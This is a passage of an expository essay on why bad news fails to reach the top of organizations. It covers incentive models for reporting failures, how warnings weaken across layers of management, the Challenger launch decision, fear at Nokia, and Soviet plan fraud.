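| Flat pay, low effort, honest reports, cancellation below 0.5 | 30 | 12.75 | 7.5 |

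With stakes of 30, flat pay is best because high effort is not worth its cost. With stakes of 120, paying for both effort and reports is worthwhile even if the principal can't commit to letting marginal projects run. With stakes of 51, a principal who can't commit to this does best by not hearing about failures at all. She keeps 13 that way, against 12.75 if she elicits reports. If she could commit, she would elicit reports and keep 14.6.

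In this example she prefers ignorance only when the stakes are between 48 and 54, and she gains little from it. Other figures would give a different range, so the example shows only that a principal can have a reason to discourage bad news without being vain or thin-skinned. If she knows that she will cancel projects whenever she hears bad news, and that this will weaken her staff's incentive to work, she may be better off with a contract that keeps them quiet.

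Levitt and Snyder suggest that police departments fit this pattern. Officers in the field have wide discretion, so their effort matters a great deal, while a police chief may gain relatively little from learning early what they are doing. Officers deal only with their direct superiors and are punished severely for problems that come to light, which almost guarantees that they will not pass bad news up. This is an interpretation, which Levitt and Snyder did not test by comparing departments.

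A boss may also avoid bad news because other people could later penalize her for having known it. Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, model a boss who can ask a subordinate about a project, knowing that shareholders or courts can find out that she asked. They penalize her if she continues the project after hearing bad news and it fails, but if she never asked, she can say she did not know.

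Suppose the boss gets 100 if the project succeeds and 30 if she stops it. The news has a 50 percent chance of being good (a 90 percent chance of success), a 40 percent chance of being bad (a 50 percent chance of success), and a 10 percent chance of being terrible (certain failure). If she does not ask for the news, she will continue and can expect 0.5 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 65. If she asks, and the possible penalty is large enough, she will continue only on good news and can expect 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60, so she does not ask. If stopping the project were worth 50 to her, asking would bring her 70, so she would ask. The more her pay favors success over a timely stop, the less reason she has to ask.

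Garicano and Rayo apply this to the oil company BP, whose chief executive John Browne had given managers more authority along with strong rewards for performance. An inquiry after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery found that many workers believed some safety incidents went unreported, partly because people feared blame. The inquiry also concluded that, before an earlier accident at BP, cost pressures had discouraged staff from asking the right questions, and that "eventually staff stopped asking". The case fits the model, but ordinary fear of punishment could also explain it, and Garicano and Rayo say they use such failures as parables, not as direct evidence of causation.

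### What gets through when nobody pays for warnings

Many contracts set no pay for a reported failure. What the boss hears then depends on how closely the subordinate's interests happen to match hers. Garicano and Rayo study this with a simplified version of a model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In the model, the subordinate knows whether the news is good, bad or terrible, and can recommend anything because nobody can check.

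Suppose that bad news means a project has a 30 percent chance of success, and that success is worth 100 to both the boss and her subordinate. After bad news, continuing is worth 30 on average to each of them. Stopping is worth 40 to the boss but only 20 to the subordinate, so she would rather stop, but he recommends continuing. He recommends stopping only when the news is so bad that the project has no real chance. The boss knows this, but she still follows his recommendations to continue because the projects he recommends are good enough on average. As a result, she also continues projects with a 30 percent chance of success, which she would stop if she knew the odds.

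The subordinate's payoff from stopping plays the same role as the wage for a reported failure in Levitt and Snyder's contract. If the boss raised that payoff from 20 to at least 30, the subordinate would give her an honest recommendation.

Garicano and Rayo illustrate the problem with JPMorgan's large "London whale" trading losses. The trader Bruno Iksil and his direct boss obscured the losses for months by recording their trades at each day's most favorable prices. It was in their interest to keep the trades open long enough for the market to turn, but the bank's top management would have wanted to know much sooner.

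### Telling the boss what the boss already thinks

A subordinate may also distort a report even if he doesn't care whether the project continues. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) studies firms that pay workers according to a supervisor's subjective opinion of their work. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* illustrates the mechanism with a boss who wants to know a number, such as the best value for a design setting. An employee can estimate it more accurately by working harder, and the boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can judge his work only by how close his answer is to hers.

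An employee rewarded for coming close to the boss's estimate does best by working carefully, as long as he doesn't know that estimate, because both estimates tend toward the truth. But suppose a manager believes a heater switch fails in 2 percent of uses, and an engineer's trials point to 15 percent. Once the engineer has heard the manager's figure, he can come closer to it by moving his answer toward 2 percent than by running more trials. The manager then takes the engineer's answer as independent confirmation of what she already believed.

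In Prendergast's model, the pressure to conform comes from the firm's need to motivate its workers, and a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that they stay honest. Levitt and Snyder similarly show that agents on flat pay have nothing to gain from hiding bad news. Both models explain why a firm might tie pay less closely to results than it could.

A post on Overcoming Bias objects that if Prendergast's model described real offices, bosses would hide their opinions until the last possible moment and keep subordinates from comparing notes, but bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that their own bosses judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them, so they have a reason to make sure everyone knows the right answer. The post offers no data for this, but it identifies an incentive that a model with only one boss leaves out.

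### Whether silence gives the failure away

One argument holds that much of this concealment should be impossible. If an employee with good results would surely report them, an employee who reports nothing must have bad results, and the boss should treat silence as bad news. Garicano and Rayo trace the argument to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom. It applies to information that people can withhold but cannot falsify, such as an audited account or a signed test record.

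Suppose that five employees have test results of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the best, and each wants the boss to think well of the result. If all five stay silent, the boss assumes that each result is the average, 3. The employees with 4 and 5 therefore gain by showing their records. Once they do, the boss knows that the remaining results are 1, 2 and 3, and assumes 2. The employee with 3 then shows the record, which lowers the average of the remaining two to 1.5, so the employee with 2 does the same. Only the employee with 1 is still silent, and the boss can infer that the result is 1.

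The argument fails if the boss doesn't know that a test took place, because an employee who says nothing may have nothing to report. It also fails if employees can alter the record, if showing it is burdensome, or if the boss would rather not know. It also requires the boss to draw the right conclusion from silence at every step, and experiments can check whether people do.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which senders held private information and receivers had to act on whatever the senders disclosed. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback. Senders who expected receivers to be trusting withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average, so withholding bad news was a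 sensible response to how receivers behaved.

A manager learns how to interpret subordinates' silence only by repeatedly finding out what they left unreported. That can happen quickly with missed weekly deadlines, but with a design fault that takes years to appear, the manager may get no feedback until it is too late.

A manager can make missing test results easier to notice by having every test numbered when the engineer schedules it. The manager can then ask for any result that is missing. This does not help with private judgments, such as x in Levitt and Snyder's model, because an engineer's feeling that a project will probably fail leaves no record that anyone could demand.

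### What later models change, and what nobody has tested

Economists who changed Levitt and Snyder's assumptions got different contracts. In *When and How to Reward Bad News*, Kuvalekar and Ravi (2018) let the agent choose how to divide his time between searching for proof that the project will work and searching for proof that it will not. He collects a wage for as long as the project lasts. Any proof he finds is public, so he cannot hide bad news, but he can avoid looking for it.

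In their model, the principal should pay either nothing for bad news or as much as for good news, never an intermediate amount like the 6 in the illustration above. They also find that it can make sense to reward bad news only on projects that look promising at the start, because the principal expects to pay the reward less often on those. This is awkward advice for a manager, since it could mean offering no reward on the projects most likely to fail.

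The timing of the agent's effort may also matter. In Levitt and Snyder's model, he has finished his work before he learns x, so he can let a doomed project run without further effort and might still win a bonus. In Li's *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026), the agent has to keep putting in effort to have any chance of success. Li mainly studies good news, which agents may hide to keep earning the higher bonuses meant for uncertain projects, and shows that the principal can get the best achievable result with bonuses that depend only on time, not on the agent's reports. For bad news, Li identifies conditions under which the principal stops the project and the agent has no reason to misreport. This is probably because someone who has to keep working for a bonus gains little by prolonging a project he knows is poor.

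The advice to tolerate some losing projects does not always hold either. In *Optimal Project Management* (2026), random shocks move a project toward completion or termination, and the principal tolerates less failure when she cannot see the agent's effort than when she can. Hidden effort causes no loss in that model if the agent needs no extra pay for bearing risk. Levitt and Snyder leave out the cost of that extra pay by assuming risk neutrality. Many employees dislike risk. They would accept less than 6 for a reported failure rather than gamble on 12, so honesty might cost less than the illustration suggests, but they would also want more pay for taking on a risky project at all.

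These contracts also have to be enforceable. An agent who admits that his project is failing must trust that he will get the agreed payment and that nobody will hold the admission against him when deciding promotions. A contract can set a severance payment, but it can hardly stop coworkers from thinking less of him, a common fear among the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed. Levitt and Snyder add that if the two sides can renegotiate the contract partway through, the principal may give up on early warnings.

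Levitt and Snyder wrote that they could not test their model directly because it was stylized and systematic data were lacking, so they offered examples instead. For instance, outside auditors and consultants can report bad news freely because they did not cause it. Levitt and Snyder suggest that firms may keep consultants only briefly for this reason, since a consultant who has helped change an organization has something to hide if the change goes badly.

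*Celebrating Failure* (Sabel, Gerstel and Wöhrmann, 2023) reports an experiment that comes closer to a test. Some companies give awards, usually with little or no money attached, to employees who took a risk on a project and then stopped it when it was failing. Participants in the experiment chose between a safer and a riskier project, later learned that returns would be lower than expected, and recommended to management whether to continue. Some knew of an award that stressed taking risks, some knew of one that stressed stopping in time, and the rest had no award.

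Both awards made participants more willing to choose the riskier project, but only the award for stopping in time made them less likely to recommend continuing with a failing one. Sabel and colleagues attribute the difference to the message of the risk-taking award, which also encouraged people to keep experimenting in the hope of a recovery. The result supports the idea that general tolerance of failure is not enough and that the reward has to be for giving up a failing project. The experiment did not measure how hard people worked, so it does not test the trade-off at the center of Levitt and Snyder's model.

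## How warnings weaken as they pass through layers of management

A contract that gives an engineer a reason to warn her manager doesn't make the manager pass the warning on. He has superiors too, and may be tempted to keep quiet or soften the report for the same reasons she was. In a large organization, a warning may depend on half a dozen people to pass it on, most of whom have never seen the engineer's tests.

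### Multiplying small losses

Suppose five managers stand between the engineer and the chief executive, and each independently passes a warning on with probability 0.8. The warning then reaches the top with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Although each manager passes on most of the warnings they receive, about two in three never reach the chief executive. For nine in ten to arrive, each manager would have to pass on almost 98 percent.

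Softening compounds in the same way. If the engineer puts the risk of a fire at 1 in 100 and each of the five managers halves it, the chief executive reads 1 in 3,200. If she would stop a launch at any risk above 1 in 500, the third manager takes the figure below her threshold by changing 1 in 400 to 1 in 800. Each manager could defend halving the figure as a matter of judgment.

Long chains also make silence hard to interpret. Suppose one product in ten has a serious fault, and engineers always notice it and never raise false alarms. If a chief executive hears nothing, the chance of a fault falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent with one manager in between, but only to about 7 percent with five.

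### What the texts of the 1960s contain

Writers usually credit this arithmetic to three American economists, Gordon Tullock, Anthony Downs and Oliver Williamson. The formula comes from Williamson's 1967 article on the limits to firm size, which *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes at length. Williamson defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If *a* is the same at every step, a hierarchy with *n* levels preserves a fraction *a*<sup>*n*−1</sup> of the original intentions. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's example, the first step preserves 90 percent of the instructions and the second 95 percent, which leaves 85.5 percent.

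Williamson's a therefore measures obedience, not how much of a warning reaches the top. But he expected control to shrink partly because each added level subjects the data passed upward to another round of copying errors, so applying his formula to warnings is a modest extension.

If managers each lose 20 percent of what reaches them, the surviving share of the message falls exponentially, while the total share lost rises by a smaller step each time, from 20 to 36, 49, 59 and 67 percent. In a passage that Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson quote in an essay for Econlib, Tullock wrote that error "would increase exponentially" with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. Taken literally, that does not describe a constant rate of loss.

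Downs (1964) states in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, without giving figures, that distortions often "tend to become cumulative rather than self-correcting" as the number of levels increases, and that officials at the top may get an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions. Errors that all lean toward good news add up over five steps, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

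Williamson's evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had each person in a chain reproduce the previous person's version of a passage or drawing. In one series, a drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat after eighteen people redrew it. Participants often believed they had left out only unimportant details. They had no careers to protect, so a message can be distorted as it passes from person to person even when no one fears punishment.

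Marris and Mueller, criticizing Williamson, argued in 1980 that errors grow in proportion to the length of the chain of command. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that if each step loses a constant percentage, it loses that percentage only of what is still intact. Their algebra is right, but the difference hardly matters when losses are small. If five steps each lose 5 percent, the total loss is 23 percent of the message when the losses compound and 25 percent when they are added.

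### When the multiplication misleads

The formula assumes a single chain. Downs thought that redundant channels and ways around middle managers look inefficient but are necessary, because they let top officials check how much distortion the official channel contains. They also raise the chance that a warning arrives, by an amount that depends on how they connect:

| Arrangement, with each manager passing on 80 percent | Chance that the warning arrives |
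|---|---|
| One chain of five managers | 33% |
| One chain, plus a direct line to the top that the engineer uses half the time | 66% |
| Two separate chains of five | 55% |
| Two managers at each of five levels, all hearing everything from the level below | 82% |

A warning is more likely to reach the top when the two managers at each level both report to both managers above them than when the same number of people form two separate chains. If one manager stays silent, the other can still pass the warning to everyone at the next level.

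These figures also hold only if managers decide independently. Suppose instead that they all act on the same rumor about whether the chief executive wants to hear about problems, and that the rumor is favorable 80 percent of the time. A warning then gets through a chain of five managers 80 percent of the time, much better than 33 percent. But a second chain adds nothing, because it fails whenever the first one does. The lost warnings are probably also the ones that matter most, since the rumor is likely to be unfavorable when the chief executive is strongly committed to a project.

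A chief executive who knows that five managers each halved an engineer's estimate of a risk can recover the estimate by multiplying the figure she receives by 32. But she will rarely know how many of them halved it, so a report of 1 in 800 could have started as anything from 1 in 800 to 1 in 25. She also can't correct for warnings that managers never passed on. If she multiplies every figure by 32 anyway, she will read an honest 1 in 100 as about 1 in 3, which gives managers who expect the correction a new reason to understate risks.

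Some kinds of information may lose little as they pass through layers of management. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* analyzes questionnaires from 2,363 people in 215 departments. Control by measuring output carried through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, while control by watching how people behave showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. The study is about supervision rather than warnings, but it suggests that a count such as "three failures in twenty trials" will survive better than an impression such as "I don't trust this switch".

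Removing layers is the obvious remedy because it leaves fewer places where a warning can stop, but it also gives managers less time to listen to each subordinate. An organization with a hundred workers needs four levels if each manager supervises five people. If each supervises ten, it needs only three, but managers have half as much time for each person. Governments have tended to add ranks. Brookings' *Fact Sheet on the Continued Thickening of Government* counts 17 different executive titles across US federal departments in 1960 and 64 in 2004. The count covers every title in use in any department, so no single report passes through 64 desks, but the growth suggests longer chains of command.

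### Filtering in the laboratory and in one company

Evidence on deliberate filtering mostly covers a single step. In three laboratory experiments published in 1974, Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts found that what people passed on depended on the message's direction (up, down or sideways) and on whether they trusted the receiver. O'Reilly's 1978 study of ambition and trust combined laboratory and field evidence. In the experiments that Barndt cites, 63 to 77 percent of the important items got through a single step. At that rate, between 10 and 27 percent would get through five steps. This is an extrapolation, and later managers may take a message more seriously if it has already survived one screening.

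Theory also gives a reason to expect less filtering in taller hierarchies. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz reasoned in 1986 that a manager who knows a superior will recheck a proposal can take the risk of passing on doubtful ones. The same should hold for doubtful warnings. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested the theory with records from a European consumer goods company of about 50,000 people, which invited all its employees in 2006 to submit ideas online. A middle manager read each idea and decided whether it was relevant locally, across the business or not at all. Ideas of wider relevance went up to senior managers, and purely local ones stayed with the middle manager and colleagues of the same rank.

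In a sample of 9,765 ideas, middle managers in more hierarchical business units passed fewer ideas up to their superiors. Each additional manager at a unit's second-highest level was associated with roughly 10 percent fewer ideas passed up. Hierarchy had no visible effect on the same managers' decisions about local ideas, which suggests that the reduction came from having to send ideas to superiors. But the sample contained only three business units, so almost any other difference between them could have produced the pattern.

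Reitzig and Maciejovsky ran an experiment with 60 students, who each played a manager screening ten ideas per round for one or two simulated superiors. After 20 identical rounds, one group continued as before, a second was fined in any round in which they sent a bad idea to a superior, and a third paid a fee for every idea they sent, good or bad. The fine represented fear of criticism, and the fee represented the lack of control that managers feel when superiors take over a decision and send back questions.

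Among students who paid the fee, adding a second superior cut the number of ideas passed up by about two per round compared with the group that continued as before. The cut among students who faced the fine was only about a quarter of an idea and was not statistically significant at the usual level. The results did not clearly support Sah and Stiglitz's prediction either, although students with neither charge passed up slightly more ideas when they had two superiors.

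The comparison suggests that the effort of passing information up can matter more than fear, much as employees who have nothing to fear may stay silent because they think speaking up is futile. But the result depends on the charges the researchers chose, and a fine in a computer game is much less frightening than an angry boss. A manager who forwards a poor suggestion for packaging also risks much less than one who reports that a launch is unsafe. The result is best read as evidence that warnings would get lost in tall hierarchies even if nobody were punished for giving them.

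### Managers who avoid knowing

The boss in Garicano and Rayo's model avoided news to escape later penalties. A middle manager also has reason to avoid it, because his superiors can use what he learns to take the decision away from him. In *Information Acquisition and Crowding Out in Regulatory Hierarchies*, Bentz models a state agency and a federal agency that both regulate a monopolist whose costs they don't know. The agencies have different aims, and the federal agency relies partly on what the state agency finds out. The state agency therefore has an incentive to learn less than it could, to keep the federal agency from interfering. This can leave the federal agency less informed even if every report it receives is true.

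People at the top may also have something to protect. Downs argues that every top official knows that much of what happens in the organization makes no sense in terms of its formal goals, and so fears thorough investigations by outsiders. Such an official has little reason to order an internal inquiry that would leave a record. Some superiors even take part in the false reporting, as happened in Soviet industry.

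A manager can also hear a clear warning and carry on. The best-documented example is the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

### The night before Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and its crew of seven died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), chaired by William Rogers, examined how news of the joint's problems had passed up through four levels. Contractors, including Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, were the lowest level. Project managers at NASA centers such as Marshall Space Flight Center were above them, followed by the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, and then Jesse Moore at headquarters.

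In July 1985, after a flight on which one joint's main seal had failed, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint or the waivers. They could have found out through other channels, but a task force of Thiokol and Marshall engineers, some of whom had documented their growing concern, did not report to Aldrich's level. Both men did receive the reviews of problems on earlier flights, but the data for this launch left out the O-rings. NASA had the redundant channels that Downs recommended, but all of them failed to convey the O-ring problem.

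On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol engineers learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit, far below anything in their data. At 5:45 p.m. they raised their concerns with Marshall by telephone. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle project manager, heard a recommendation to delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, who was also on the call, heard only "some questions and issues". Lovingood told Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz did not, and later confirmed to the Commission that this had been his decision.

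A second conference began at about 8:45 p.m. Thiokol recommended in writing against launching below 53 degrees. Marshall's managers challenged this sharply. George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, and Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer in private. Their engineers repeated their objections, but a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement. Moore and Aldrich did not hear about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition.

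The Commission thought it highly unlikely that those who made the final decision would have launched if they had known all the facts. It also found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference and that none sat on the team that managed the final countdown, so NASA's safety staff could not have told them.

The warning reached Marshall at close to full strength. Four managers at one company then withdrew it, and one manager at NASA kept it from going higher. This is closer to the calculation in which each manager either passes a warning on or doesn't than to the one in which each halves the risk.

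### Estimates a thousand times apart

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a shuttle flight was to end in disaster. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher risks coming from working engineers and the lowest from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Two of the 135 missions the shuttles eventually flew ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68.

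Turning a risk of 1 in 100 into 1 in 100,000 would take ten managers, each halving it, and NASA had nothing like ten levels between the engineers and the top. The gap seems instead to have arisen because NASA officials did not start from the engineers' estimates. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, and Feynman thought that great care might bring the rate for such rockets to a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected this method, arguing that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

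Engineers also disagreed among themselves, so opinion did not divide neatly by rank. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put the chance of main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA management again gave 1 in 100,000. Rocketdyne's engineers had built the engines, and their estimate was less than a thirtieth of Marshall's, which suggests that closeness to the work does not always make people more pessimistic. Feynman collected some of these estimates in informal interviews, so the figures are rough.

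### Fear or shared belief

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the disaster differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Her main idea is the normalization of deviance, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarizes as a gradual process in which people redefine something anomalous as normal. NASA had not designed the O-rings to erode, but after the first damaged ring came back from a successful flight, engineers and managers found reasons to accept a little erosion, and each further success made the next decision easier. Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which an organization's layers and divisions keep information from people even when nobody is hiding it. On this account, those who approved the launch were following accepted practice and mostly believed what they reported.

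If fear kept the warnings down, managers should have privately believed the risk was worse than they reported, whereas if Vaughan is right, their private and official views should match. The Commission's findings favor Vaughan on the months before the launch. It concluded that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers appeared to have thought the erosion risk critical. It based this partly on letters and memos from the time, which are better evidence than testimony because by 1986 the managers had reason to say that their mistake had been honest. Even Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who argued hardest against the launch, testified that he had had a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

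Feynman described the same decline in standards. Officials noted that erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman wrote that if a bridge beam cracked a third of the way through under its ordinary load, the design would have failed. Standards for the main engines had a similar history. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the certified time. By 1986, NASA was letting some turbine blades run for times at which inspectors had already found cracks.

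The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry in 1986, also doubted that poor communication was the root cause of the accident. It blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, who had failed to act on a worsening problem. If that is right, more complete reports might not have saved the crew.

Shared belief explains the evening before the launch less well. The engineers objected in writing to launching at 26 degrees and kept objecting, so they did not consider it routine and fear had not silenced them. Thiokol's managers accepted their advice, then dropped it within hours, without new test results, after NASA, their customer, had complained. The Commission concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer. It also found that NASA minimized the joint problem in briefings and reports to management as the problem grew,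 which is hard to explain by structure alone.

So routine and shared belief probably explain the long series of approvals, while pressure from a superior or customer better explains the reversal. Vaughan's supporters can point to the shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003 after managers had grown used to foam striking the wing, but Columbia is not an independent test of the theory because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the official report that draws the parallel.

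A promise not to punish bad news can help a manager who privately thinks a joint is dangerous, but not one who sincerely thinks it is safe, because he has no bad news to report.

### Fear in both directions at Nokia

Fear is much more prominent in a study of Nokia, the Finnish company that led the world mobile phone market until Apple and Google entered it. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), by Timo Vuori and Quy Huy, draws on 76 interviews with top and middle managers, engineers and outside experts about the years 2005 to 2010.

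Top managers were afraid of competitors and of disappointing investors. They pressed middle managers to deliver new phones quickly, without fully revealing how serious they thought the outside threat was. Middle managers were afraid of their superiors, some of whom had a reputation for shouting, and of losing status or their jobs. They kept quiet about problems with the company's aging software, Symbian, or gave optimistic accounts of what they could deliver. Top managers, many of whom lacked the technical knowledge to see through this, believed the company could do more than it could and kept demanding it.

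At Nokia, the fears of middle and top managers therefore reinforced each other. Middle managers who didn't know how threatened the company was had less reason to risk reporting bad news, and top managers who heard only optimism had no reason to lower their demands. A simple calculation of how warnings weaken along a chain of managers misses this effect because it assumes that each manager's willingness to pass on a warning is fixed.

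People gave these accounts after Nokia had lost its market, when fear of a bad-tempered boss was easier to blame than their own misjudgment. Nokia might have lost to Apple even with honest reports, since knowing that Symbian was failing would not by itself have produced a replacement. But people at different levels described the same pattern from opposite sides, which makes it less likely that one group invented it to excuse itself.

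## How Soviet managers hid missed targets from the planners

In Soviet industry and farming, a manager's immediate superior often knew that a report was false and helped to produce it, whereas middle managers at Nokia misled the people directly above them. The Soviet managers and their superiors together deceived the planners and ministers in Moscow. The Russian name for the practice, pripiski, comes from a verb meaning "to add on", because managers added fictional output to their reports of plan fulfilment. Harrison calls it plan fraud and has studied it in the records of Soviet courts and Communist Party investigators from 1943 to 1962.

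### The plan, the bonus and the ratchet

Planners gave each ministry and region an output quota, which the ministries and local authorities divided among factories and farms. Managers' pay and reputations depended on the ratio of output to quota. The economist Joseph Berliner, whose 1957 book drew on interviews with Soviet emigrants, found that a factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200 percent. The rest of the management team also lost money. A director who could see in the second week that the factory would miss its monthly quota earned nothing by reporting it, whereas the contract in Levitt and Snyder's model would have paid for the warning.

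Many shortfalls were not the director's fault. Suppliers failed to deliver, and planners sometimes raised a quota without notice. But the bonus depended only on the result, so directors were punished for missing a target even when they had not caused the shortfall.

Similar incentives may have similar effects in private companies. Harrison cites a 2009 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, in which 6.6 percent of firms that did not tie senior executives' pay to performance had experienced accounting fraud, compared with 15.5 percent of firms where performance determined more than half of that pay. The two kinds of firm may differ in other ways, such as size or industry, so the comparison doesn't prove that performance pay caused the fraud.

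Doing too well was also risky, because planners tended to base the next quota on what a factory had already achieved. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the device that turns in only one direction. Suppose a factory can make 110 tons in a good month and 102 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. Its quota is 100 tons. The director gets a bonus of 30 percent of a month's salary for meeting the quota, plus 2 percent for each extra ton. If he never reports more than 100 tons, he gets 30 percent every month. If he reports 110, he gets 50 percent that month. But if the planners then raise the quota to 110, he will meet it only in good months, and his bonus will average 15 percent unless he overstates his output in bad months.

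The figures in this example are invented, but the false reports that party investigators uncovered fit the pattern. In the 16 cases where Harrison could find the claimed result, the lowest claim was 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9 percent. The state paid generously for exceeding the plan, but most managers who falsified their results claimed little or nothing above the target. Planners therefore overestimated what factories produced in bad months and underestimated what they could produce in good ones.

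### The trials and the party investigations

On July 16, 1946, the Soviet government issued a secret decree that defined plan fraud as a "criminal, anti-state practice" and condemned prosecutors and courts for treating it leniently. Courts around the country held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. Prosecutors charged 249 people in the first four months, and the courts convicted 242 of them. Most of those convicted went to prison, and four received death sentences. Officials sent Moscow short summaries of 59 of the trials, which form the first of Harrison's two sets of cases.

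The second set comes from the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Most managers belonged to the party, and the party had to expel them before a court could try them. The commission's files for 1943 to 1962 contain 101 investigations of plan fraud, and investigators judged 88 of the complaints substantiated.

The average fraud covered a shortfall of 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party investigations, although only 10 trials and 29 investigations have a usable figure. In the party cases, the average fraud lasted more than seven months and cost the state nearly 1.7 million rubles, at a time when an average public employee earned between 570 and 1,000 rubles a month. Managers and their teams gained far less, an average of about 170,000 rubles in the 11 party cases with a figure, mostly in bonuses for plans they had not fulfilled.

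### Four ways to meet a plan on paper

Harrison sorts the party cases by how the manager covered the shortfall.

Some managers kept hidden reserves of materials, equipment, workers or land to use when supplies failed. In 1958, a cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew part of its crop on undeclared land, which made its yields look higher than they were. Hidden reserves worked well as insurance, which may explain why only five such cases appear in the files. All five were discovered because the manager was committing other abuses and an insider reported them.

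Others borrowed output from the following month. On August 31, 1943, tank factory no. 255 in the Urals city of Cheliabinsk told Moscow that it had fulfilled its August plan. It did not fulfil the plan until September 15, which left only half a month for the September plan. On the last day of September, 44 percent of that plan was unfinished. The regional party secretary told the director to finish it by October 5. On October 2 the factory reported 100.3 percent fulfilment, but it did not finish the September plan until October 15, and by then it had reported no output for October. Meanwhile, the minister for the tank industry had congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew the factory had not earned the prize and began to grumble, which was probably how the fraud came to light.

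Simple fraud was riskier because the manager could not expect to make up the shortfall. In the last days of 1960, Cheliabinsk's city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished, although the blocks lacked floors, plaster, water, drainage and heating, and some had no roof. Residents' anger made the scandal public.

In joint schemes, the buyer took part because the fraud helped both sides fulfil their plans. In November 1960, the Ukrainian government was 147,000 tons short of the potatoes it had to send to its industrial eastern provinces, and let farms meet the plan with certificates for potatoes to be delivered in spring. Officials in Ovruch district issued receipts for 2,000 tons, and the state buying office paid the farms 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. The farms agreed to pay 700 rubles for each ton they failed to deliver. They had no potatoes to deliver in spring, so they paid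 1.4 million rubles. The records showed that the farms had sold 2,000 tons and the buying office had resold them at the planned profit, although the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and the eastern cities had not received the potatoes.

Other joint schemes counted real goods twice. In 1958, officials in a district northwest of Moscow had a dozen farm managers pool their cash and send agents to buy dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold the products to the state as their own.

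| Method | Party cases | Share in agriculture | Average size, as a share of a year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | 5 | 20% | 3% (1 case) |
| Borrowing from the next month | 21 | 0% | 7% (12 cases) |
| Simple fraud | 15 | 20% | 17% (4 cases) |
| Joint schemes with buyers | 23 | 96% | 18% (9 cases) |

Another 31 cases lack enough detail to classify, and some cases involved more than one method.

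Unless a manager had hidden reserves, the buyer was the greatest danger, since a customer notices when tanks or potatoes do not arrive. The manager could keep the customer quiet by promising later delivery, as in borrowing, or by sharing the success, as in joint schemes. Dozens of people could therefore know about a fraud without much raising the chance of punishment, because each had a reason not to report it.

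Larger rings had more people to confirm the story, but also more who might talk. Among the exposed rings, Harrison found fewer of medium size (roughly three to five people) than a standard statistical distribution would predict, and infers that rings of that size were the best at escaping detection. This inference is indirect because it depends on an assumption about how many rings of each size existed.

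### Why superiors joined in

Local party and government officials built their careers on having the farms and factories below them fulfil their plans smoothly, so when a director admitted a shortfall, the officials had one too. The Cheliabinsk party secretary who discovered that factory no. 255 was behind could have informed Moscow, but he preferred to let the factory catch up quietly. About a fifth of the 454 people accused in the party investigations were officials above the manager in the party, the local government or the ministry. Among the 163 defendants in the summarized trials, the share was only about 6 percent.

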